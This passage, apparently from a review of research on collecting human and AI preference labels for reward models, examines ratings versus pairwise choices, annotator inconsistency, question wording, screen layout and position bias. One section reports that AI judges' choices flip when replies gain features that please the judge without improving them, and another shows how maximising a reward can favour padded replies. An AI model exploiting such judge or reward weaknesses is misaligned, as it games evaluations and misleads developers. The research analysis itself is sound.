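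Wang and colleagues also cleaned the answers. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and the final preference was the average of the three most similar answers. For example, from −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first reply, they would keep −1, 2 and 3. They dropped the pair if the remaining answers were still too far apart, as these are. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raw preferences scored 0.49 and the cleaned ones 0.84. The researchers take this to show that removing outliers improves agreement, but keeping the most similar answers would raise the score even if annotators answered at random.

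Reward models trained on ratings and on pairwise preferences performed about equally well. On RewardBench, where each of 2,985 tasks requires a reward model to score a good reply above a worse one, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0%. The best model trained on preferences from scratch scored 92.7%, with large preferences counting for more than slight ones in training. Using only which reply was preferred, the score was 91.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels doesn't matter much if training uses all the information in them, including the strength of preference.

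Combining the labels worked better still. A reward model trained first on ratings and then on preferences reached 93.7%, and a further adjustment brought it to 94.1%. Ratings and choices seem to contain slightly different information, even when the same person gives both a minute apart.

These results support using either response scale when raters see both replies together. They don't cover replies rated separately, because everyone in the study saw both replies when they rated them.

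### The same people, at different times

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of replies from the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Two annotators judged each pair, and each used both methods on different occasions, with the items reshuffled in between. In one task they rated single replies from 1 to 5, and in the other they compared two replies and chose one or neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

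This design can compare a change of method with a change of annotator. In the table, "no contradiction" means that the two answers matched or at least one was a tie.

| | Same answer | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 86% |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 81% |
| One person, rating and choosing | 60% | 88% |

When the same person rated outputs and also chose between them, the two sets of labels agreed about as much as labels from two people using the same method. Annotators often disagree, so changing the method had a large effect. Still, only 12% of people's choices directly contradicted their own ratings.

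Dsouza and Kovatchev go further and argue that the two methods may measure different things, partly because agreement between methods was weaker than agreement within a method. As the table shows, it wasn't weaker in the full data. It became weaker only after they removed pairs on which the two annotators had differed widely, which raised agreement among choosers to 67% and agreement between methods to 62%. But this filter favours agreement within a method, because it removes the pairs where that agreement is low.

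Again, we have no comparison of one person using the same method twice, so we can't tell whether changing the method had any effect. It had none if these annotators would also have given the same answer only 60% of the time when repeating a choice unchanged, and a large one if they would have done so 85% of the time.

They also found that pairs which divided the annotators under one method usually didn't divide them under the other (the correlation was only 0.2). They infer that the difficulty of judging a pair depends more on the method than on the pair. But each pair had only two annotators, so whether they disagreed was largely luck, and the correlation would probably have been low even if both rounds had used the same method.

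### Comparing replies to different prompts

A pairwise choice shows which of two replies an annotator preferred, but not whether either was good. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, tried to recover some of this missing information by asking people to compare replies to different prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for four fruits other than apple, and the reply is "Apple, Orange, Banana, Grape". That reply loses to any list without apple. But if another prompt asks for beach activities and the reply is "wear sunscreen, don't litter", an annotator asked which reply better answers its own prompt might well prefer the faulty fruit list, because the other reply contains no activities.

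So the fruit list can lose one comparison and win the next even if the annotator's opinion hasn't changed. An ordinary reward model is trained only on comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so it never learns how the two cases relate. Adding 10 to all its scores for one prompt would change none of its predictions. Ratings allow comparison across prompts only if annotators apply the same standard to each.

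Annotators agreed slightly less often when comparing outputs from different prompts than from the same prompt. Two annotators agreed on 69% of pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, and on 62% when the summaries were of different posts. For replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they agreed on 70% of pairs from the same prompt and 69% from different prompts. The gap for summaries is plausible, since the annotator has to keep two source texts in mind.

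The researchers then trained a language model with Joint Preference Optimization, which can learn from both sorts of comparison. This model's replies beat the reference replies more often than those of a model trained with the standard method, by 5.2 percentage points for summaries and 3.3 for dialogue. This suggests that comparisons across prompts are useful for training. It doesn't show that they are better judgements, because a method that can learn from more kinds of comparison has an advantage regardless of their quality.

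### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge outputs, and these models are cheaper to study than human judges. An AI judge can also rate each reply with no memory of the others, which a human annotator in the middle of a long batch can't do.

In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and choices disagreed at almost the same rate as people's, but outright reversals made up 8.9% of its pairs, compared with 14.2% for people. The remaining disagreements involved a tie. The ties in its choices also differed from people's. The prompt let it answer only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", and the researchers recorded a tie when its answer changed with the order of the replies, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. They call this hedging, but it is closer to an inability to tell the replies apart, or a preference for one position. The similar disagreement rates are therefore not evidence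 that people and the model judge in similar ways.

GPT-4, a stronger model, still gave ratings that disagreed with its pairwise choices on 50% of comparisons. The more recent *TrustJudge*, a paper on inconsistent AI judges, reports an inconsistency rate of 23.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a different dataset and its own definition of inconsistency. The researchers reduced this to 14.9%, in part by using all the probabilities that the judge assigned to the possible scores. A judge that gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 then awards 4.4 instead of 4. Fractional scores preserve small differences that whole numbers hide, so a good part of the original disagreement probably came from the coarse scale.

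Finer scores can't remove all of the disagreement. An AI judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match all three choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. *TrustJudge* found conflicts of this general kind in 15.2% of cases before its corrections. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, as a result, when a benchmark compares every model with one baseline model, the ranking can depend on which baseline the researchers picked.

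Choices by AI judges also seem easier to manipulate than scores. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong et al., 2024) found that AI judges favored long replies and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two replies than when they scored each alone. This bias shrank when the judge assessed each reply separately before choosing. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) added features to weaker replies that appealed to the judge without improving the replies. Choices flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% for preferences based on separate scores. Some of this difference may be another effect of the coarse scale, because a whole-number score doesn't change until the added feature is worth a whole point, while a choice between close replies can flip for much less.

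Hsee and Zhang's work on book sales gives some reason to expect people to behave the same way, since comparison made small differences look important. But the AI results can't establish this, and the rates of 35% and 9% can't be used to estimate the rates for people. A language model's preference for a confident tone comes from its training, and a person who notices padding in the longer of two replies may hold it against the writer. The arithmetic limits of ratings apply to any judge, because whole numbers hide small differences and no scores can reproduce circular preferences.

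### Are choices more reliable?

Researchers often justify collecting choices by calling them easier and more reliable than ratings. *Baby Bear* (2024), a paper on rating scales, illustrates the usual argument with two reviewers, one who gives five stars to any product that isn't bad and another who saves five stars for products that exceed expectations. Comparing two items is simpler and reduces such errors of individual judgement. Ratings can have some of the same advantage, however, because harshness also mostly cancels out when the same annotator rates both replies.

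This may be why Dsouza and Kovatchev, who derived each preference from one person's two ratings, found so little difference. Agreement between people, adjusted for chance and for the size of the disagreement, was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for preferences. On this evidence, choices aren't noticeably more reliable than ratings. However, the raters were 33 students who had trained together for an hour, so they may share a standard that a large pool of crowdworkers would lack.

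Even if one method produced clearly higher agreement, its labels wouldn't necessarily be more trustworthy, because agreement measures reliability (whether annotators give the same answer) and not validity (whether the answer is right). In the car registration example, separate ratings favoured the incomplete reply in 90% of rating pairs, so two randomly chosen pairs would agree 82% of the time. When annotators saw the replies side by side, 75% picked the complete one, so two of them would agree only 62.5% of the time. A team that chose its method by agreement would therefore use separate ratings and train on labels that wrongly favour the incomplete reply.

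To test validity, researchers need evidence about quality other than the labels. For the registration replies, they could ask the office what it requires, and for a piece of code, they could run it. Such tests are rarer than measures of agreement. One comes from peer review, where AI judges have trouble with absolute standards. A study cited in *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) found that ChatGPT recommended accepting 1,243 of 1,558 papers. *From Replication to Redesign* instead had AI judges compare papers in pairs, which identified high-impact papers better than ratings did. Pairwise comparison also favoured less novel topics and made the selection of institutions more unequal. Impact is independent of the judges' answers, but it isn't the same as quality, and the judges weren't human.

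Wang and colleagues' comparison on RewardBench is the closest thing to a validity test for human labels, and it found that ratings and preferences performed about equally well. The test is imperfect because GPT-4 supplied the reference answers for parts of the benchmark. On the hardest chat tasks, their best reward model was within 2.2 points of a leading rival, whose training data included GPT-4's judgements, where people had supplied the answers, but 11 to 19 points behind where GPT-4 had. A reward model can gain that much on a benchmark by matching the preferences of whoever supplied the reference answers.

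## How much do question wording and screen layout change the labels?

A team that has settled on pairwise choices still has to word the question and arrange the screen. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the question by changing nothing else. They used a simple game instead of chatbot replies so that everyone would agree on what counted as a good result.

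In the game, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the game. Participants learned these values by playing, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

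Suppose two paths start in the same place and last three moves. The first heads away from the goal, picks up two coins and scores −1. The second heads straight for the goal, picks up no coins and scores −3. The first path has the better immediate outcome by 2 points, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second. It will lose 6 more points covering that distance, so overall it is the worse decision by 4 points.

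A participant can therefore pick the detour when asked about outcomes and the direct path when asked about decisions, without contradiction. Changing the question this way mostly changes the criterion, like asking which reply is more accurate instead of more helpful. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves the criterion open. So the experiment mainly tests whether annotators apply a criterion when the question names one, and changing only the frame would presumably have less effect.

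### A small shift in a small study

The researchers measured the shift with two versions of the Bradley–Terry formula. In one, a path's score is the number of points it collects, and in the other it depends on how many points the vehicle loses by not making the best possible moves. Labels from people asked about immediate outcomes fitted the points-collected version slightly better than labels from people asked which path they preferred (p < 0.05). Labels from people asked about decision-making fitted the points-lost version slightly better, but this difference wasn't significant. That fit may have had little room to improve, since people in the paper's experiments tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions even without being told to.

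The evidence for even this small shift is weak. The significance test treats every label as independent, although only nine people produced each set. If each person labelled 50 pairs, and labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the group's 450 labels would carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested four intended shifts across two experiments. If wording had no effect, four independent tests would have a nearly one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant result.

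They then fitted a reward function to each set of labels, worked out how a vehicle would drive to maximise it, and counted the points that vehicle would actually earn. Both more specific questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the open question did, provided the fitting used the matching version of the formula. This suggests that a team could choose its question to suit its training method. But the researchers judged the result by eye from graphs, and all the training sets were subsets of labels from the same few people. Labels that fit the formula better also don't always produce a better reward. In another experiment, people trained to add up the points gave labels that fitted the points-collected version much better, yet the rewards learned from them were poor.

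A follow-up added tunnels that move the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could have an unlucky outcome. This time ten people answered each question. The researchers intended one new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. The labels shifted in that direction, but not significantly. They did shift significantly towards reflecting the quality of the decisions, which the researchers hadn't intended. The question that asked directly about better decision-making produced no significant shift.

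With ten people per group, this result could be due to chance. If it isn't, the researchers misjudged how people would read their question. A team that asks "Which reply is more useful?" can't be sure which criterion annotators will apply until it has checked.

Annotators' beliefs about how their labels will be used can also affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they thought the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. An instruction that mentions training may therefore lead annotators to choose what they think the system should learn instead of what they prefer, even if the question stays the same.

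### The same question on a different screen

Moving a question to another screen doesn't change its meaning, so a change of layout is closer to a frame in the strict sense. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts. Each person judged whether up to 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, with the same definitions in every layout. All five groups judged the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet in each group. The annotators labelled single tweets rather than choosing between replies, but the experiment was much larger than the one with the delivery vehicle.

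| Layout | Labelled offensive language | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

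Annotators applied each label least often when the two questions shared a screen. The hate speech button came first there, and some people may have stopped after choosing one label. That would explain the drop in offensive language labels better than the drop in hate speech labels. Kern and colleagues also suggest that seeing the categories together made people dwell on the difference between them, which is the distinction bias that Hsee and Zhang described. They acknowledge that they should have included a version with the buttons reversed to estimate the effect of order.

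Question order mattered most when annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each question. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came on the first pass and 54.4% when it came on the second. For hate speech, the shares were 33.5% and 31.8%. Fatigue is a likely cause, though people on the second pass had also seen every tweet before. When annotators answered both questions about a tweet before moving to the next, the order barely changed the share labelled offensive and changed the share labelled hate speech by 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as highly significant, but a simple calculation that treats all 18,000 labels as independent puts it at only about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

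Kern and colleagues report that in a similar 2022 study by Beck and colleagues, 46.6% of tweets were labelled hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share labelled offensive changed little, at 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. With both questions on one screen, the share labelled offensive was 40.0%, higher than with either order on two screens, whereas in the 2023 study it was lower. Both studies found layout effects of several points, but because combining the screens had opposite effects, neither gives a correction that another project could apply.

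### What happened to the trained models

Kern and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested each copy on 750 new tweets with labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% for the copy trained on the one-screen labels to 80.2%. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

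The models also made different predictions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the four models trained on labels from split screens agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90 about offensive language, but with the one-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. All five were trained on the same tweets, so the one-screen model had apparently learned a somewhat different standard. The predictions about hate speech showed no such gap.

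But the models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts. They should have done better if each layout had produced its own learnable standard. The layouts may have affected how noisy the labels were as much as what the labels measured.

A layout that makes annotators more willing to call everything offensive may do little harm to pairwise preferences, because it affects both replies and changes a choice only if it affects one more than the other. Tweets labelled one at a time can't show whether that happens.

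### AI models as annotators

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models react to layout in the same way. It had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs. The models answered the two questions together, in either order, or separately. They labelled tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and gave either a label alone or a label with a confidence score. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, so the study did not test wording.

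Unlike the human studies, this one had every model label every tweet three times under each design, which provides a baseline for interpreting changes between designs. On the same kind of scale, median agreement was 0.91 when the design stayed the same and 0.76 when it changed. The drop probably understates the effect of the design because, for the second figure only, Reiter and colleagues first took the most common of the three labels, which removes some random variation.

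Batching six tweets in one prompt had the largest average effect of any design change, lowering the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. It raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Across all combinations of model and design, the share labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, and much of that range comes from the choice of model.

The abstract compares the variation across all 12 AI designs with the variation across the five human layouts, but no human layout asked for confidence scores. Without the AI designs that did, the standard deviation of the share labelled offensive was 4.6 points for the AI models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, it was 5.1 points for the models and 2.7 for people. This comparison is still slightly biased against the models, because no human layout grouped tweets into batches.

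The change tested on both people and models, asking the two questions together, affected people's labels more. Putting both questions on one screen lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points. For the models, the share rose by 2.7 points if the question about offensive language came first, and by 1.1 points if the question about hate speech came first, which was the order people saw. A pilot with human annotators would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the models, and a pilot with models could mislead a team designing a screen for people.

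Asking for confidence scores also changed the labels, raising the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't measure stability across designs, but their figures are less clear. On average, stated confidence was 5 to 6 points away from the rate at which labels agreed across designs, compared with 7 to 10 points for repeated runs of one design. However, a close average match doesn't show which labels will change, because a model with 90% stable labels could achieve it by giving every label 90% confidence.

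### Asking for the worse reply

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" something and whether it should "allow" it. Asking annotators which reply is worse, instead of which is better, is a similar change in wording. It would matter for safety if looking for the worse reply made annotators more alert to harm.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, suggest that the usual question does have a drawback. They used ten publicly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question of what, in one word, is the best thing ever. A token is a word or piece of text that the model handles as a unit, and there were about 128,000 or 256,000 possible answers, depending on the model. They did the same for the worst thing ever, and compared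 the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are.

When the prompt was for the best thing, the scores of nine of the ten models differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When it was for the worst thing, five models showed the opposite pattern. Christian and colleagues compare this with Shafir's finding that people attend to strengths when choosing and to weaknesses when rejecting. They propose that asking annotators only for the better reply may make reward models too insensitive to differences among bad replies, which are the differences that matter for avoiding harm.

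The experiment doesn't test this proposal, because it changed the question that the reward model was scoring answers to, rather than the question annotators answered when they produced the training labels. The prompts "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever" also have different right answers. "Love" is a good answer to the first and a bad answer to the second, while "table" is a poor answer to both. The researchers note that the scores for the two prompts aren't simple opposites, but the scores from a perfect reward model wouldn't be simple opposites either.

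Another, simpler explanation for a reward model that can't tell bad replies apart is that its training data may have contained few pairs in which both replies were bad. Asking which reply is "worse" instead of "better" wouldn't make those pairs more common.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by showing all annotators the same pairs of replies, randomly assigning each annotator to say either which reply is better or which is worse, and training one reward model on each set of labels. They could then check which model better separates mildly bad replies from dangerous ones. Christian and colleagues tested no annotators. The custody results suggest that any effect would depend heavily on the pairs. The hypothesis is plausible, but neither the custody results nor the reward models' scores show that annotators behave this way when they compare AI replies.

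### Left or right

The side of the screen on which a reply appears is purely a matter of framing, since it doesn't make the reply any better. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared AI judges with people on 27,734 pairs of replies that people had already judged. Three AI models chose between the replies in each pair, which were presented in random order.

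| Judge | Picked the second reply | Effect of moving a reply from first to second place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 6.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 22.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52.1% | 4.2 points |

The last column follows from the middle one. If Claude picks the second reply 61.2% of the time, a reply wins on average 61.2% of the time in second place and 38.8% in first, a difference of 22.4 points. By the earlier rule for flip rates, Claude would change its choice on at least 22.4% of pairs if the replies swapped places. The researchers had removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, which probably left more close calls, where position can change the choice.

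Wedgwood and colleagues shuffled the replies after people had already chosen between them for other projects, so the order in the shuffled pairs can't show whether position affected those choices. The chosen reply came second almost exactly half the time, but shuffling would produce that result even if the original annotators had chosen the reply on the left 60% of the time. To measure the effect of position on people, a researcher needs to know where each reply was when the person chose it.

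The order of the replies should be random when labels are collected, so that position doesn't consistently favour one model. This prevents bias in the average result, but position can still make individual labels wrong. Modelling the effect belongs in the training stage.

### One annotator, two wordings

The studies of people described so far gave each person only one version. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had, in effect, judged the same thing twice. They describe four ways a dataset could check whether an annotator is consistent. The annotator can judge an identical item again at another time, an equivalent item in different words, the same pair of replies in reverse order, or different items that concern the same value.

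Few existing datasets allow such checks, because annotators rarely see an item twice. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings discussed earlier, the researchers used software to find seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, which 100 annotators had rated. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent and judged one prompt to be more harmful in each of the other four.

Of the 281 observations on equivalent pairs, 47 differed by more than 30 points, which is the 16.7% mentioned earlier. Another 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and the remaining 70.8% by 15 or less.

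The study compares only three pairs of equivalent wordings, so one unusual pair could account for most of the large differences. The similarity threshold was also quite low, at 0.7 on a scale where identical meanings score 1, so the claim that the pairs are equivalent depends on the researchers' own judgement.

That judgement is open to question. In one of the pairs they treat as equivalent, one prompt is a question about how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app "without exploiting" it. In the other, someone who says they are studying penetration testing asks for the steps. One annotator rated these 93 and 12. The first prompt rules out misuse and the second doesn't, so it would be reasonable to rate them somewhat differently, though the gap is surprisingly large and it is odd that the more careful-sounding request got the 93. Frisch's method of showing people both versions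 and asking whether they should be treated alike would have helped here.

Two of the paper's other figures can't both be right. It reports that 240 of all 673 paired ratings in PluriHarms differed by at least 15 points, but it also puts 65.1% of the 392 ratings on non-equivalent pairs, or about 255, in a category defined as a difference of 16 to 30 points. If the figures for the equivalent pairs are correct, most of those 240 differences came from pairs where the researchers *expected* the ratings to differ. The overall rate of 35.7% is therefore not a good measure of how often wording changes people's answers.

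Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with minor changes to the wording of prompts, and about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores. The researchers describe the survey as supplementary and not designed as a controlled experiment, and it adds little evidence.

Both sources of evidence concern the wording of the prompt being judged, not the question put to the annotator. They also use ratings rather than comparisons. A person who rates a prompt 40 and a reworded version 60 has changed their rating a lot, but might still make the same choice both times if asked whether that prompt or a different one is more harmful.

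### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should treat inconsistent answers differently depending on their source. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. Political scientists have studied these since the 1960s, when Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. A *constructed preference* is one the person works out on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A *measurement artefact* comes from misreading the task or the screen. Even a *genuine preference* may waver if the person hasn't fully made up their mind.

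Of 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator had rated an identical reply twice, at least 15 points apart, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One constructed preference was for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The annotator rated it 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In one artefact, the AI had repeated the user's message, and the annotator rated this reply 47 and 1.

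The researchers selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the figures don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. To estimate how often people contradict themselves, we would also need the number of identical replies that they rated consistently. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this pattern largely reflects their method, because they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. If other replies were on the screen, even a greeting might deserve different scores depending on what those replies were.

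In PRISM, 19.9% of similar pairs received ratings at least 15 points apart, but the median annotator's rate was 56.4%. For both figures to be true, some annotators must have contributed many consistent pairs while many others contributed only a few pairs each. An annotator with a single pair can only have a rate of 0% or 100%, so the claim that inconsistency is normal for a typical annotator needs caution.

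### Carelessness and noise

A few careless annotators can't explain all the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that these persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with content and wording. Ordinary lapses could still contribute, because someone can pass an attention check and then skim the next reply. The person who gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the question seems to have done this, as the researchers acknowledge.

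Another objection is that training already accounts for noise. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves, and an extended version could give each annotator a different level of reliability. The researchers agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat that as a weak preference and train on it. But they argue that any noise model should distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

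They also argue that the noise isn't purely random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had roughly the same average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

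This is their strongest reply, but the rating scale could produce some of the same pattern. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't contradict themselves by 15 points, so annotators who give high ratings will tend to look consistent. Removing any large group of annotators would also reverse some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

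Neither reply shows how much of the inconsistency comes from wording. On the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. In PRISM, where the paired items were close to identical, 19.9% differed by at least 15. The datasets and tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but the comparison suggests that many of the changes in PluriHarms might have happened without any rewording. Checking this would require the same people to rate identically worded prompts twice, and PluriHarms contains no such repeats.

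## What does a reward model learn from framed labels?

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the screen or the question, so a reward model can account for their influence only by changing the scores. One can work out how the scores change by adding the influence to the formula, calculating the labels annotators would give, and fitting the ordinary formula to those labels.

### A bonus for one side of the screen

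Suppose annotators slightly favour whichever reply appears first. The formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + b·s)))

Here b is the size of the bonus, and s is 1 if A appears first and −1 if B does. Suppose A's true lead is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.3. When A appears first, the total is 1.1 and 75% of annotators pick A. When B appears first, the total is 0.5 and 62% pick A. If the project always shows A first, the reward model learns a gap of 1.1. If it randomises the order, 69% pick A overall and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.78.

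Randomising doesn't quite recover 0.8 because the formula's curve flattens as it approaches 100%. The bonus adds 6.0 points to A's share in one order and takes away 6.8 in the other. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI judges, proves that averaging the shares from both orders never changes which reply is ahead but always pulls the result towards 50%. The effect is tiny for a small bonus but grows quickly as the bonus increases. A bonus of 1.5 would shrink the gap of 0.8 to 0.49. Including the bonus in the formula avoids this shrinkage, because the gaps in the two orders, 1.1 and 0.5, average exactly 0.8.

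For human annotators, the position bonus seems to be small. Wang and colleagues found a 5.1% difference in favour of the second reply. If position caused all of it and the replies were evenly matched, the bonus would be about 0.1, and with sides randomised, it would change a gap of 0.8 by less than 0.01. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI evaluation in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the replies swapped. People were over 90% consistent on average, so position can't have shifted their choices by much more than 10 percentage points.

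AI judges can favour one position much more strongly. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, they picked whichever reply came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. This preference was over three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, so the bonus may depend on the question. The direction also varies, since all three AI judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested favoured the second reply.

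### Separating position from quality

Wang and colleagues can't be sure that position caused their 5.1% difference, because stronger models may have written more of the second replies. If reply A appears first on every screen and 75% of annotators pick it, the labels fit a reward lead of 1.1 for A with no bonus for appearing first just as well as a lead of 0.8 with a bonus of 0.3.

Showing the pair in both orders solves this, but Cai and colleagues prove that it isn't always necessary, because a loop of comparisons also works. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named reply appears first each time. The three differences in score add up to zero, so what remains is three times the bonus for appearing first. But if the new model's reply is always on the left and the old model's is always on the right, researchers can't tell from any number of labels whether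 annotators prefer the new model or the left side.

In *DIAL*, Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 AI judges, with every comparison shown in both orders, and fitted a separate position bonus for each judge. For five judges that were sensitive to order, they then kept mainly one order, with only 5% of comparisons swapped. The pooled AI judgements became much worse at predicting human choices when the model ignored order, but not when it included position terms. The test was deliberately unbalanced, so a project that randomises its sides has much less to gain from these terms. *DIAL* also doesn't show how large the position bonus is for people, because it fits position terms only for the AI judges.

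### Weights that depend on the question

The wording of the question needs a different kind of term, because a change that affects both replies equally cancels out. One that might not cancel out is a change in how much annotators care about strengths and flaws:

score under a given question = (weight per strength × strengths) − (weight per flaw × flaws)

In the boiler example, reply A has two more strengths and two more flaws than reply B. The weights below are invented to reproduce the 65% and 35% shares used earlier.

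| Question | Weight per strength | Weight per flaw | A's lead over B | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which is better?" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 | 65% |
| "Which is worse?" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 | 35% |

If half of the labels come from each question, 50% favour A and the reward model gives the two replies equal scores. Labels chosen by coin toss would lead to the same result, although each group here had a clear preference.

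In the position example, A led in both orders, so pooling the labels changed only the size of its lead. Here A leads under the "better" question and B leads under the other, so the pooled winner depends on the share of labels from each. If 70% come from the "better" question, A is 0.23 ahead, and if 30% do, B is 0.23 ahead. Randomly assigning annotators to the two questions produces an even mix, but that doesn't make the result correct.

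The position example also has an obvious right answer, the score without the bonus, because nobody thinks being on the left makes a reply better. Framing has no equivalent answer, because any score needs a weight for flaws. There is no reason to think that weights of 0.65 for both strengths and flaws are right just because they are halfway between the two groups.

Training a model to maximise these scores can greatly magnify the effect of a modest difference in weights. Under the "better" weights, adding one strength and one flaw to a reply raises its score by 0.3. Ten such additions raise it by 3, and the formula predicts that 95% of annotators would prefer the longer reply to the original. Under the "worse" weights, it predicts that 95% would prefer the original. A model trained to maximise the score under the "better" weights is therefore rewarded for making all ten additions. Real annotators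 would probably lose patience with the reply well before the tenth mistake, but a reward model cannot learn this from pairs that differ by only one or two flaws.

### More labels of the same kind

Suppose the developers want strengths and flaws to count equally, so that the right share for A is 50%, but they ask every annotator which reply is better. A's expected share is then 65%, however many labels they collect. The standard error is 4.8 points with 100 labels and 0.5 points with 10,000. Collecting a hundred times as many labels therefore reduces the typical error, counting both bias and chance, only from 15.7 points to 15.0.

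If the project splits the original 100 labels evenly between the two questions, the average of the two shares also has a standard error of 4.8 points, but it is unbiased for this target. Asking both questions therefore does not reduce precision, as long as the developers want an even mix.

### Finding the weights

To estimate how the weights depend on the question, researchers need to assign the two questions at random, collect labels for both, and record which annotator answered which.

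The pairs need to vary too. The boiler replies alone can't determine the weights, because a share of 65% shows only that a strength counts for 0.3 more than a flaw. Weights of 1.3 for a strength and 1.0 for a flaw would fit as well as 0.8 and 0.5. A second pair whose replies differ only by two strengths would separate the weights. If 83% favored the stronger reply under "better" and 73% under "worse", a strength would have a weight of 0.8 under "better" and 0.5 under "worse".

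Most preference data contain nothing of the sort. Ghafouri and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for repeated items.

### When nobody records the question

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as an unrecorded question or the annotator's identity. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels ranks replies by Borda count, a score from voting theory that equals a reply's average share of the votes against the other replies.

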